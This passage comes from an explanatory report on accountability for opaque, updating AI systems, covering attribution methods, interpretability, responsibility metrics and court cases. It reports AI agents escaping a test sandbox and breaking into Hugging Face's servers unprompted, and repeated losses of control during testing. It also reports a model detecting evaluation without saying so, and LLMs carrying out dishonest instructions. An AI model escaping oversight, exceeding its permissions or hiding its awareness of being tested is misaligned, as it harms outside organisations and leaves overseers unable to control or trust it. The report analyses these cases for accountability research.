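SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, have both properties.

Even with a single input, an attribution can fail to show how a score would change if that input changed. Suppose the triage model used only pulse to give each patient an urgency score from 0 to 100. By completeness, the attribution for pulse must equal the patient's score minus the baseline average. The man has a pulse of 110 and a score of 60, and the average is also 60, so his pulse gets an attribution of zero. One possible model adds two points for each extra beat per minute around 110. Another gives a score of 60 to everyone with a pulse between 100 and 120. Both can have an average of 60, depending on how they score patients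 with much slower or faster pulses. The man's chart would be the same under either model, but a slightly faster pulse would raise his score only under the first.

The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. The inspector wants to know whether the score stays flat or rises when one input changes a little, and she decides by looking only at the attributions. Her specificity is the probability that she correctly answers "flat" when the score is flat, and her sensitivity is the probability that she correctly answers "rises" when it rises. Both are worst-case figures, calculated for whichever possible model would mislead her most. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

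specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

She could do as well by tossing a coin, which gives her 0.5 for each. The same limit applies to any other pair of responses she wants to tell apart.

The theorem requires the input to vary over a continuous range, although the researchers say a similar proof works for inputs with more than a few distinct values. The baseline must also include cases outside the small range of interest, and the set of possible models must be broad enough to include simple functions made of straight-line pieces, as it is for ordinary neural networks. If the inspector knows that the model is linear, the theorem does not apply and the attributions are reliable.

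Methods that fail in the worst case can still work well on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with neural networks trained on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used each method to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case in question did much better on some of the tables, but no better than guessing on the images.

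People do draw these conclusions from attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took near-zero attributions to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. A court or regulator could make the same mistake with the man's chart. The chart correctly divides up the difference between his score and the average, but it doesn't answer the family's question.

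A more direct method is to change the man's pulse in the record, run the same version again and see whether the priority changes. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that repeating this enough times gives a reliable answer if there is a known limit on how sharply the output can change. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect more than 90 per cent of cases in which a model was sensitive to small changes in a group of ten inputs, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. The method also requires a copy of the version that ranked the man.

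Retraining creates another problem when inputs carry overlapping information, as pulse and temperature do in a patient with a fever. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete, and includes a computer-checked version of the proof. The argument depends on there being equally good models that rely on the inputs differently. If this week's version relies more on pulse and next week's more on temperature, a faithful ranking has to change between them. The hospital might then receive a different list of main reasons every week with no change in accuracy.

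### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to understand the computation inside a model. For years, the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, aimed for a full account of how neural networks work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

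Lindsey's reasons matter for accountability. Investigators of recent incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets, have needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to this. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

One newer tool translates a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe the activations in words and another to reconstruct them from the description. Both models were rewarded for accurate reconstruction. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the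 tool revealed cases in which the model had detected that it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this. The researchers had to confirm their findings by other methods, because the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true. An investigator could use such a description as a lead but would need other evidence to support it.

Some researchers are more hopeful about fully understanding models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that earlier work misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata believes, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

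In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Comparing each neuron before and after additional training also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that the training had introduced. An inspector could make a similar comparison after each weekly update. However, researchers had produced the behaviours in these tests for study, and a harmful change in a triage model might be harder to recognise.

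Even a complete account of the model's neurons would leave the hospital to decide how much weight chest pain should have.

### Scoring the people who approved an update

Somebody approved the model's release, whatever happened inside it. Suppose three managers at the provider review each update, and all three approve the one that later fails the man with chest pain. Each might say the update would have gone out anyway.

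Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to measure each manager's part. The usual test of causation asks whether the outcome would have been different without the act. This test gives an odd result for an election won by 11 votes to 0, because no single vote made the difference and so nobody caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern ask instead how many other things would have had to change before the act became decisive. If the smallest such number is k, the degree of responsibility is

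1/(1 + k).

An act that did not contribute to the outcome scores 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have had to switch sides before one vote could decide the result, so each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning voters was decisive and scores 1.

The managers' scores depend on the release rule.

| Approvals needed | Managers who approved | k | Score of each approver |
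|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | All three | 2 | 1/3 |
| Any two | All three | 1 | 1/2 |
| All three | All three | 0 | 1 |
| Any two | Two of the three | 0 | 1 |

If one approval is enough, one manager's approval would have mattered only if the other two had refused. If all three approvals are needed, any manager could have stopped the update alone. Three managers can each score 1, so the scores are not shares of a fixed total, and a forum cannot use them directly to divide compensation. A provider could also lower everyone's score by adding unnecessary approvers. If any one of ten managers could release an update and all ten approved it, each would score 1/10.

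The scores also depend on how the investigator describes the events. If the software releases an update as soon as the first approval arrives, only the first manager caused the release. She still scores 1/3, because the others would have approved if she had refused, but the other two score 0. An investigator whose records don't show the order of the approvals would give all three the same score. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) argues that disagreements about causes are often disagreements about which causal model to use. The mathematics can make such a disagreement precise, but it can't determine which model to use.

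Chockler and Halpern separate blame from responsibility because blame depends on what people knew. They define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility that person could expect before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, if a manager's approval was decisive and she put the chance of harm at 2 per cent, her degree of blame is 0.02. If the forum instead judges her by what she should have known, and proper checks would have raised her estimate to 50 per cent, her degree of blame is 0.5. The result therefore depends heavily on the disputed standard of care.

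The measures leave out a person's intentions and alternatives by design, and Chockler and Halpern accept that moral judgement requires both. A manager who approved the update to meet a sales target gets the same responsibility score as one who approved it to fix a dangerous fault. The score also does not reflect seniority or whether a junior manager could have refused without losing her job.

The idea also works for parts of a software system. *FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applied it to film and shopping recommendations. In its film example, nine programs, called routes, each proposed films for one user, and further steps combined the proposals into a list of ten, which left out *Mary Poppins*. Switching off one particular route did not get the film onto the list. Switching off three others did not either, but switching off all four put it in sixth place. The first route's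 degree of responsibility for the exclusion was therefore 1/4.

Li and colleagues examined 258,809 such cases. When they switched off one component at a time, they found between 0.36 and 7.45 per cent of the instances in which a component bore some responsibility. An engineer who tests each part of a system this way and reports that none made a difference may have missed nearly every such instance. The fuller audit required running every combination of nine or ten components, up to 1,024 in all. The researchers do not claim that this would be feasible for a large commercial system. Their results also identify only causes and do not address intent, liability or remedies.

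### Proving that a procedure was followed

A provider that cannot prove its model behaves well may still be able to prove how it tested the model. Li and colleagues note that cryptographic systems can prove that someone ran an agreed audit on particular data and a particular model without revealing the data or the model. Typically, the provider first publishes a digital fingerprint of each file used in the audit, including the model, the test records and the scoring rule. Changing a file would change its fingerprint. After the tests, the provider supplies a mathematical proof that the reported result came from the files with those fingerprints, which an outsider can check without seeing the files.

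With such a system, the provider could show that it ran 3,000 tests on Tuesday's version before release, and that this version, not a later corrected one, produced the man's priority from the data on record. The inspector could check these claims without having to trust the provider or see its code. This helps with opacity that comes from trade secrets, but it does not make the model itself easier to understand.

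A provider could also give a perfect proof that it had followed a poor test plan. The proof also wouldn't show that the nurse had typed in the right pulse. Nobody can reconstruct a deleted model from its fingerprint, so the hospital would still have to require the provider to keep copies.

### Questions a system can answer

In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) suggest specifying transparency by the questions people need answered. They start with a person's role, such as job applicant, recruiter or auditor, and list the questions that person has reason to ask, given the role's rights and duties. They then map how information moves through the whole decision process, including the human steps, and check whether the process contains enough information to answer each question. A system is transparent to people in a role to the extent that they can answer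 their questions from the part of the process they can access.

Brännström and colleagues developed the method on an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was assessing before adopting it. When an applicant asks why she was rejected, the answer depends on the recruiters and the competing applicants as well as the software. The provider may have part of the answer and the deployer the rest, so neither can give it alone. The researchers set aside whether the person would understand the answer. They argue that the information has to exist before anyone can give a truthful explanation, and that an explanation tool applied to a process without that information may mislead people.

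In the triage case, the man's wife might ask whether last week's version would have given him a higher priority. If the provider still has that version, it and the hospital can answer her by running it on his record. She might also ask whether the nurse would have sent him straight to a doctor without first seeing the model's priority. If the nurse never recorded her own judgement, no explanation of the model can answer that. The hospital could make the question easier to answer for future patients by having nurses enter their own priority before they see the model's.

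## Accidents, lawsuits and experiments that show who gets blamed

If the triage nurse had recorded her own priority before seeing the model's, she could later show what she had thought. She may need to, because she is closest to the patient when the model goes wrong. Prosecutors, juries and tribunals have dealt with several cases of harm involving an automated system, and they have not always blamed the same kind of person. The table compares five of these cases, all from North America.

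| Case | Who could have prevented it | Who had to answer | Forum | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, 2018 | Safety driver, Uber, state regulators | Safety driver | Criminal court in Arizona | Guilty plea in 2023 |
| Tesla Autopilot crash, 2019 | Driver, Tesla | Tesla | Federal jury in Miami | Tesla's appeal pending |
| Air Canada chatbot, 2022 | Air Canada | Air Canada | Small-claims tribunal in British Columbia | Decided in 2024 |
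| Workday's job screening | Workday, employers | Workday | Federal court in California | No ruling yet on whether the software discriminated |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | State attorneys general, court in San Francisco | Suit filed in November |

### The driver of the Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel, assigned to watch the road and take over if the software failed. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, police determined that Vasquez had been watching an episode of *The Voice*.

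The software did not consistently classify Herzberg as a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, and it predicted her path wrongly. It identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the crash, too late to brake safely. Investigators traced the problem to a design that did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's engineers could have changed that design, and they could have explained the flaw without knowing what every parameter in the system did.

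The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, attributed the crash to several parties. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report, gives the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. The NTSB also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It added that Arizona had not supervised the testing closely enough. The agency asked federal regulators to review automated test vehicles before allowing them on public roads, according to METRO Magazine's *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019).

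The NTSB can only investigate and recommend. The criminal court could impose punishment, but it dealt only with Vasquez. A county prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled privately with members of Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum sentence of a year in prison. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Under the plea agreement, the conviction could become a misdemeanour once she completed probation, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*.

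*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this kind of outcome before prosecutors charged Vasquez. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, this can happen by accident or on purpose. Elish developed the idea from well-known accidents and the media coverage of them. In a newspaper column reproduced on his blog, Memex, John Naughton likens the Uber driver's position to that of the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France plane.

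The term covers people who are blamed for something they had little control over, and Vasquez fits it only in part. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe, so she did have real control. But Uber had given one person the tedious job of supervising a machine that seldom needed intervention, and people are known to do that job badly. Vasquez could be guilty of looking away and also be taking the blame for Uber's decision. A nurse who has accepted hundreds of sensible priorities before getting a bad one is in a similar position, and disciplining her would not explain why the hospital had relied on her to notice.

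### A jury divides the blame

In another crash, the manufacturer was held accountable although the human driver was mostly at fault. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using the Autopilot driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone, and while he was bent down looking for it, the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injuring her boyfriend (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla argued that McGee was speeding and had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not built for, and that its marketing had encouraged them to trust the system too much.

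In August 2025 a Miami jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled separately. According to *Benavides v. Tesla*, by the defence-side law firm WSHB, this was the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to the operation of Autopilot.

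The jury's percentages differ from the degrees of responsibility that Chockler and Halpern calculate. On the plaintiffs' account, the crash would not have happened if McGee had watched the road or if Tesla had restricted Autopilot, so each failure would score 1. The jury had to make the shares add up to 100, so it also had to decide whose conduct was worse, which no causal measure could have determined.

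Electrek, a news site that covers electric vehicles, argues that the verdict matters because jurors saw internal Tesla evidence and could weigh the company's marketing. The jurors were judging what people at Tesla had known and decided, so they did not need a complete account of how Autopilot's neural networks processed the scene in front of the car.

In February 2026 a federal judge refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, so the verdict could still be overturned. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, since the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The business lobby's brief, listed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), objects to a legal duty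 to install features that are not standard in the industry. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor can introduce it again.

Both briefs raise the question of what standard Tesla had to meet. The foundation's point about the driver is weaker than it looks, because punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla behaved, and a company can behave very badly even if it causes only a third of the harm. The Chamber's point is harder to answer, because if no other manufacturer had the feature, jurors had to decide for themselves what a careful company would have done.

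### Answering for a chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It suggested that customers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket. Air Canada did not allow this and refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

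Rivers found that Air Canada owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). He awarded $650.88 in damages. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI, although the case is often cited as one about AI.

That uncertainty limits the case as a precedent for learning systems, and small-claims decisions do not bind other courts anyway. But the tribunal was able to decide without knowing how the chatbot worked. Air Canada gave no information about this, which did not help its case. Once the customer had shown that the answer was wrong and that he had relied on it, the airline had to show that it had taken care. The dispute was easy to resolve because the chatbot's answer could be checked against a correct one and only one company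 was on the other side, whereas a patient who challenged a triage priority would have neither advantage.

### Suing the supplier

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts that every company rejected him, often within minutes and often before anyone there had opened his file. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

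US discrimination law mainly covers employers, so Mobley gave three reasons why it should also apply to their supplier, Workday. In July 2024 the court rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates for employers. The court did not need to decide whether Workday was an indirect employer, because it accepted as plausible that Workday was the employers' agent. On that theory, the employers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others, as described in Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

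This is a direct legal answer to the problem of many hands. A company that sells a passive tool can say its customers made the decisions, but if customers delegate those decisions to the company, it may also be liable for them. The theory depends on what the software did in practice. It would be harder to apply to the triage model, where a nurse accepts or overrules each priority, unless she accepted nearly all of them without reviewing them.

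In May 2025 the court conditionally certified the age-discrimination claims as a collective action, which lets other applicants join. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), the group may include millions of people. In January 2026 Workday argued that the age-discrimination statute does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage one group, whether or not anyone intended it. HR Dive reports that Workday based this argument partly on a Supreme Court decision about how judges should interpret statutes. The court ruled partly against Workday. The case continues, and nobody has yet proved that the software discriminated.

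Disparate impact matters for opaque systems because it concerns outcomes. Mobley's lawyers could compare how often the software rejected older and younger applicants with similar qualifications, without having to explain why it rejected him or show that anyone at Workday wanted it to. If Workday's legal argument had succeeded, the applicants would have needed evidence of intent, which is much harder to find in a trained model.

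### AI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Without being told to, AI agents running on the models got out of the isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

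The incident differs from the earlier cases because there was no driver to blame and the agents chose the target themselves. It resembles the situation Matthias described, in which a machine does something nobody commanded or predicted. Several forums still began asking OpenAI to account for the incident within weeks.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises, at the company's invitation. Two of the investigators work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third was a contractor from Redwood Research. OpenAI could redact their report, but they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They could ask questions and publish a judgement but could not penalise the company. Before the report appeared, METR had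 called for companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones or review the investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

In August 2026 Alabama issued a subpoena, which the Alabama Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). According to the Iowa Attorney General, a coalition of states blamed OpenAI for managing the test badly. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order against the practices,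 repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) adds that the state wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices.

California treats unpredictability as grounds for blame, whereas Matthias treated it as an excuse. The state's complaint alleges that an attack of some kind was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models "do not behave predictably" and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state does not have to show that anyone at OpenAI expected the agents to choose Hugging Face. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci made the same argument about a commander who deploys an unpredictable weapon.

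No court has ruled on these allegations. The complaint says that agents had left the test environment in the weeks before the attack and that OpenAI ignored or missed the signs. It also says that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the intrusion, and that the company has since admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. There is some evidence that other laboratories share the problem. Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its records and found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. But companies may share a problem because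 nobody knows how to prevent it or because the whole industry is careless. The defence works only if nobody knows how to prevent it, and the court would need a standard of care that does not come from the industry alone.

California also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state. Accountability in Bovens's sense requires a single forum to have both information and the power to impose sanctions. If California is right, the state had that power but too little information, and the investigators who worked inside the company had information but could not impose sanctions.

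Criminal law is less certain. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, note that the main US statute on computer intrusion requires intent or recklessness, and that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system commits the intrusion. They see a plausible case for recklessness when a company deliberately switches off safeguards and leaves a capable model some connection to the internet. They also cite a 1991 decision that upheld a man's conviction for releasing a self-replicating program that caused damage without further direction from him.

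Cohen and colleagues, whose law firm advises companies in such investigations, recommend recording each decision to reduce safeguards, along with the risks considered and the people who approved it. They want the record to give the company a defence, but it would also give a court the name of someone who could explain the decision. Courts often lack such a name in cases with many contributors.

### How cases come to light

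These cases show that courts can hold companies liable even when a system is opaque or acts without instructions. A tribunal made an airline pay without learning how its chatbot worked, and a jury found Tesla partly liable. The cases cannot show how often operators take the blame in place of companies, or how often nobody is held accountable.

To estimate that, researchers would need a list of all comparable accidents, including those that led to no charge, lawsuit or news story. Prominent cases are not representative of that list. A private settlement usually ends the public questioning, and many harms never reach a forum because the victim does not notice them. Mobley could see a pattern in more than a hundred rejections, but someone rejected once would have had no reason to suspect the software. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's disclosure had not detected the intrusions before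 Anthropic found them.

Money also affects who becomes a defendant. A lawyer for an injured person has good reason to sue Tesla, which can pay $243 million, even if a driver was more at fault, while a prosecutor looking for a clear breach of duty has good reason to charge the person who was looking at a phone. The Uber and Tesla outcomes may therefore differ because one case was criminal and the other civil, but two crashes are too few to separate that effect from the cases' other differences.

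### Experiments on blame

Experimenters can separate such causes by inventing accidents and changing one detail at a time. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to read about a car that kills a pedestrian while two drivers share control. The main driver steers, and a second driver can intervene. The researchers varied which driver was a human and which was a machine.

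In some stories, the main driver is on a safe course and the second driver wrongly takes over, so only the second driver makes a mistake. In others, the main driver is heading for the pedestrian and the second driver fails to intervene, so both make mistakes. Participants said how much blame each driver deserved. When only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

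The Uber crash closely resembles the stories with two mistakes, since the software was driving toward Herzberg and Vasquez did not take over. The Benavides jury, which put two-thirds of the fault on the driver, McGee, also fits the pattern. Neither case tests the pattern, because nobody knows how the same jurors would have judged a human in the machine's place, and McGee may simply have behaved worse than Tesla.

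Awad and colleagues worried that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers and suggested that legislators set the safety standards instead. The Benavides verdict is some evidence against that worry, because the jurors added $200 million to punish the company. They had sat through a trial about the company, whereas participants in the experiment read a short story about a car. People may excuse a machine but still be angry with its maker once they have seen how the maker behaved.

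If the pattern holds for hospitals, the triage nurse is in a difficult position. If she accepts a bad priority from the model, both have made a mistake, and observers would tend to judge the model leniently. If she overrules a good priority, the mistake is hers alone. But the experiments were about cars, and people may judge a nurse with a full waiting room more kindly than a driver.

### Experiments on delegation

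In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied what people do before there is any harm to blame on anyone, when they can leave the dishonest part of a task to a machine. They ran 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants saw die rolls and received more money for reporting higher numbers, so they could earn more by lying.

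Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine, in one of three ways:

- They wrote explicit rules, such as which number to report when the die showed a three.
- They chose the data to train the machine on, which came from more or less honest reports.
- They set a goal on a scale running from maximum accuracy to maximum profit.

About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves, compared with about 75 per cent when they wrote rules for the machine and only 12 to 16 per cent when they set it a goal. People who set a goal could move the scale towards profit and leave the machine to work out how to get there, without having to spell out the lie as they would in a rule.

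In further experiments, participants gave written instructions to either a person or a large language model. Those instructing a model did not always ask for more cheating, but the models were much more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Warnings written for the particular task reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

The results give some support, though only indirect, to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's worry that people who can escape blame take less care. Participants faced no punishment whichever method they used, and the methods differed in how directly participants had to ask for the lie. The stakes were also small, and cheating at dice for money differs from approving a risky update.

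None of the five cases matches the experiment well. Nobody alleges that OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face, or that Uber wanted its car to ignore pedestrians. A closer match would be a hospital manager who tells the provider to shorten average waiting times and does not ask which patients will wait longer. A forum that looked only for someone who had ordered the model to neglect patients with chest pain would find nobody. It would do better to ask who set the target, because the manager could not blame the model for that decision.

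## Laws and regulatory rules for systems that change after release

After the harm had happened, the courts and tribunals in those cases had to decide who was accountable, mostly under laws that predate learning systems. Legislators have since tried to assign accountability in advance, including for systems that change after release. Their texts are evidence of how far rules can do this before anyone knows how a system will behave.

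### Liability for a product that keeps learning

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a law from 1985, a person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. Software counts as a product, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, which a correction in May 2026 changed.)

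The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The maker of a kettle can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the kettle was sold. Software makers largely lose this defence because a manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates. During that time, it is liable for defects caused by its software, by an update or by the lack of an update needed for safety. The provider of the triage model releases a new version every week, so it cannot escape liability by arguing that the model was safe when the hospital bought it.

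Courts must also consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects a product's safety. The European Union's recitals, introductory paragraphs that guide judges without binding them, add that a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. EU legislators thus reached a different conclusion from Matthias, who thought unpredictability made it unfair to hold the maker liable.

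The provider cannot reduce what it owes the man by blaming the nurse for accepting the low priority, as companies blame human operators in Elish's moral crumple zones. A manufacturer remains fully liable to the injured person even if someone else's act or omission contributed to the harm, although national law may let it recover some of the money from others. A contract, such as a licence, cannot limit that liability either. For the harms covered, this removes much of the barrier that Nissenbaum called ownership without liability.

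Those harms are death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss do not qualify by themselves, and only natural persons can claim. So the new rules would not have covered Mobley's job rejections, Moffatt's air fare or Hugging Face's break-in, even if they had happened in Europe.

### Proving a defect in an opaque model

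A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the manufacturer disclose relevant evidence. The court can require the manufacturer to compile new documents and present them in an understandable form. Judges can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees the documents or attends the hearing, so secrecy no longer justifies withholding everything.

Courts must presume that the product was defective if

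- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, such as a glass bottle exploding.

A further presumption deals with technical complexity. If a claimant would face "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect or the causal link even after disclosure, the court must presume whichever is too hard to prove, as long as the claimant shows that it is likely. The recitals list machine learning as one source of such difficulties. Under the recitals, a claimant need not explain how an AI system works, or how its workings make the causal link hard to prove. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

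Opacity can therefore count against the provider. The man's lawyers could argue that a defect was likely without finding out why the model ranked him low. They could present testimony from doctors who would have treated him at once and test results showing that the same version misjudged similar patients. The provider would then need evidence that the model was safe, which is harder to produce if its own engineers do not understand it.

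The EU's presumptions do not settle what counts as a defect. Suppose one version of a triage model wrongly gives low priority to one emergency patient in a thousand, including a man with chest pain, while experienced nurses make that mistake with two in a thousand. A court might still find the model as safe as the public was entitled to expect. Another court might decide that the public expects any triage system to recognise chest pain. The EU's legislators set no error rate, and a single rate could hardly suit products as different as kettles, cars and triage models.

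The recitals also allow a court to find some products defective because they belong to the same production series as one already proven defective. This makes sense for pacemakers from one factory line but is harder to apply to 52 weekly versions of a model, since models trained in the same way can fail in different ways, as D'Amour and colleagues found.

A provider can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the provider controlled the product. The makers of opaque models will probably try this defence, since nobody knows how to find every fault in a neural network. The defence should fail if ordinary tests on patients with chest pain would have revealed the problem, whether or not the provider ran them. A fault that only a million tests would reveal is a harder case, and courts have not yet heard one.

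It is also unclear how the duty to disclose applies to deleted versions. The duty covers evidence that the manufacturer has, so a provider that overwrote an earlier version of its model could reply that it has none. A court might treat that as a failure to disclose, but the text does not require it to. The law is clearer when it requires a product to keep logs, because a product that cannot do so is presumed defective.

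### Slow adoption in national law

An injured person generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until their country has adopted it in national law. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to do this, and many are running late. With less than four months left, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another twelve countries had draft legislation, seven had taken first steps and five, including Spain, had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, but on 4 December Austria still had only a ministry's draft, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

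Member states generally may not make the rules stricter or more lenient, but some differences will remain. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, whereas Germany keeps it for most products. The same undiscoverable defect could therefore lead to compensation in Finland but not in Germany. Finland and Sweden also propose to help claimants whose difficulties are less than "excessive", which the Directive may not permit.

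Older products raise a question that matters for any system with regular updates. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update after the start date may bring an older product under the new rules. If product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial when it meets two conditions:

1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
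2. It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk.

An AI system's continuous learning can meet this test. The changed system then counts as a new product from the day of the change, and a new ten-year period for claims begins. But if the hospital bought its model in 2025 and the provider's risk assessment had foreseen weekly retraining, ordinary updates might never meet the test. The man might then have to rely on the old law, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product.

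### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

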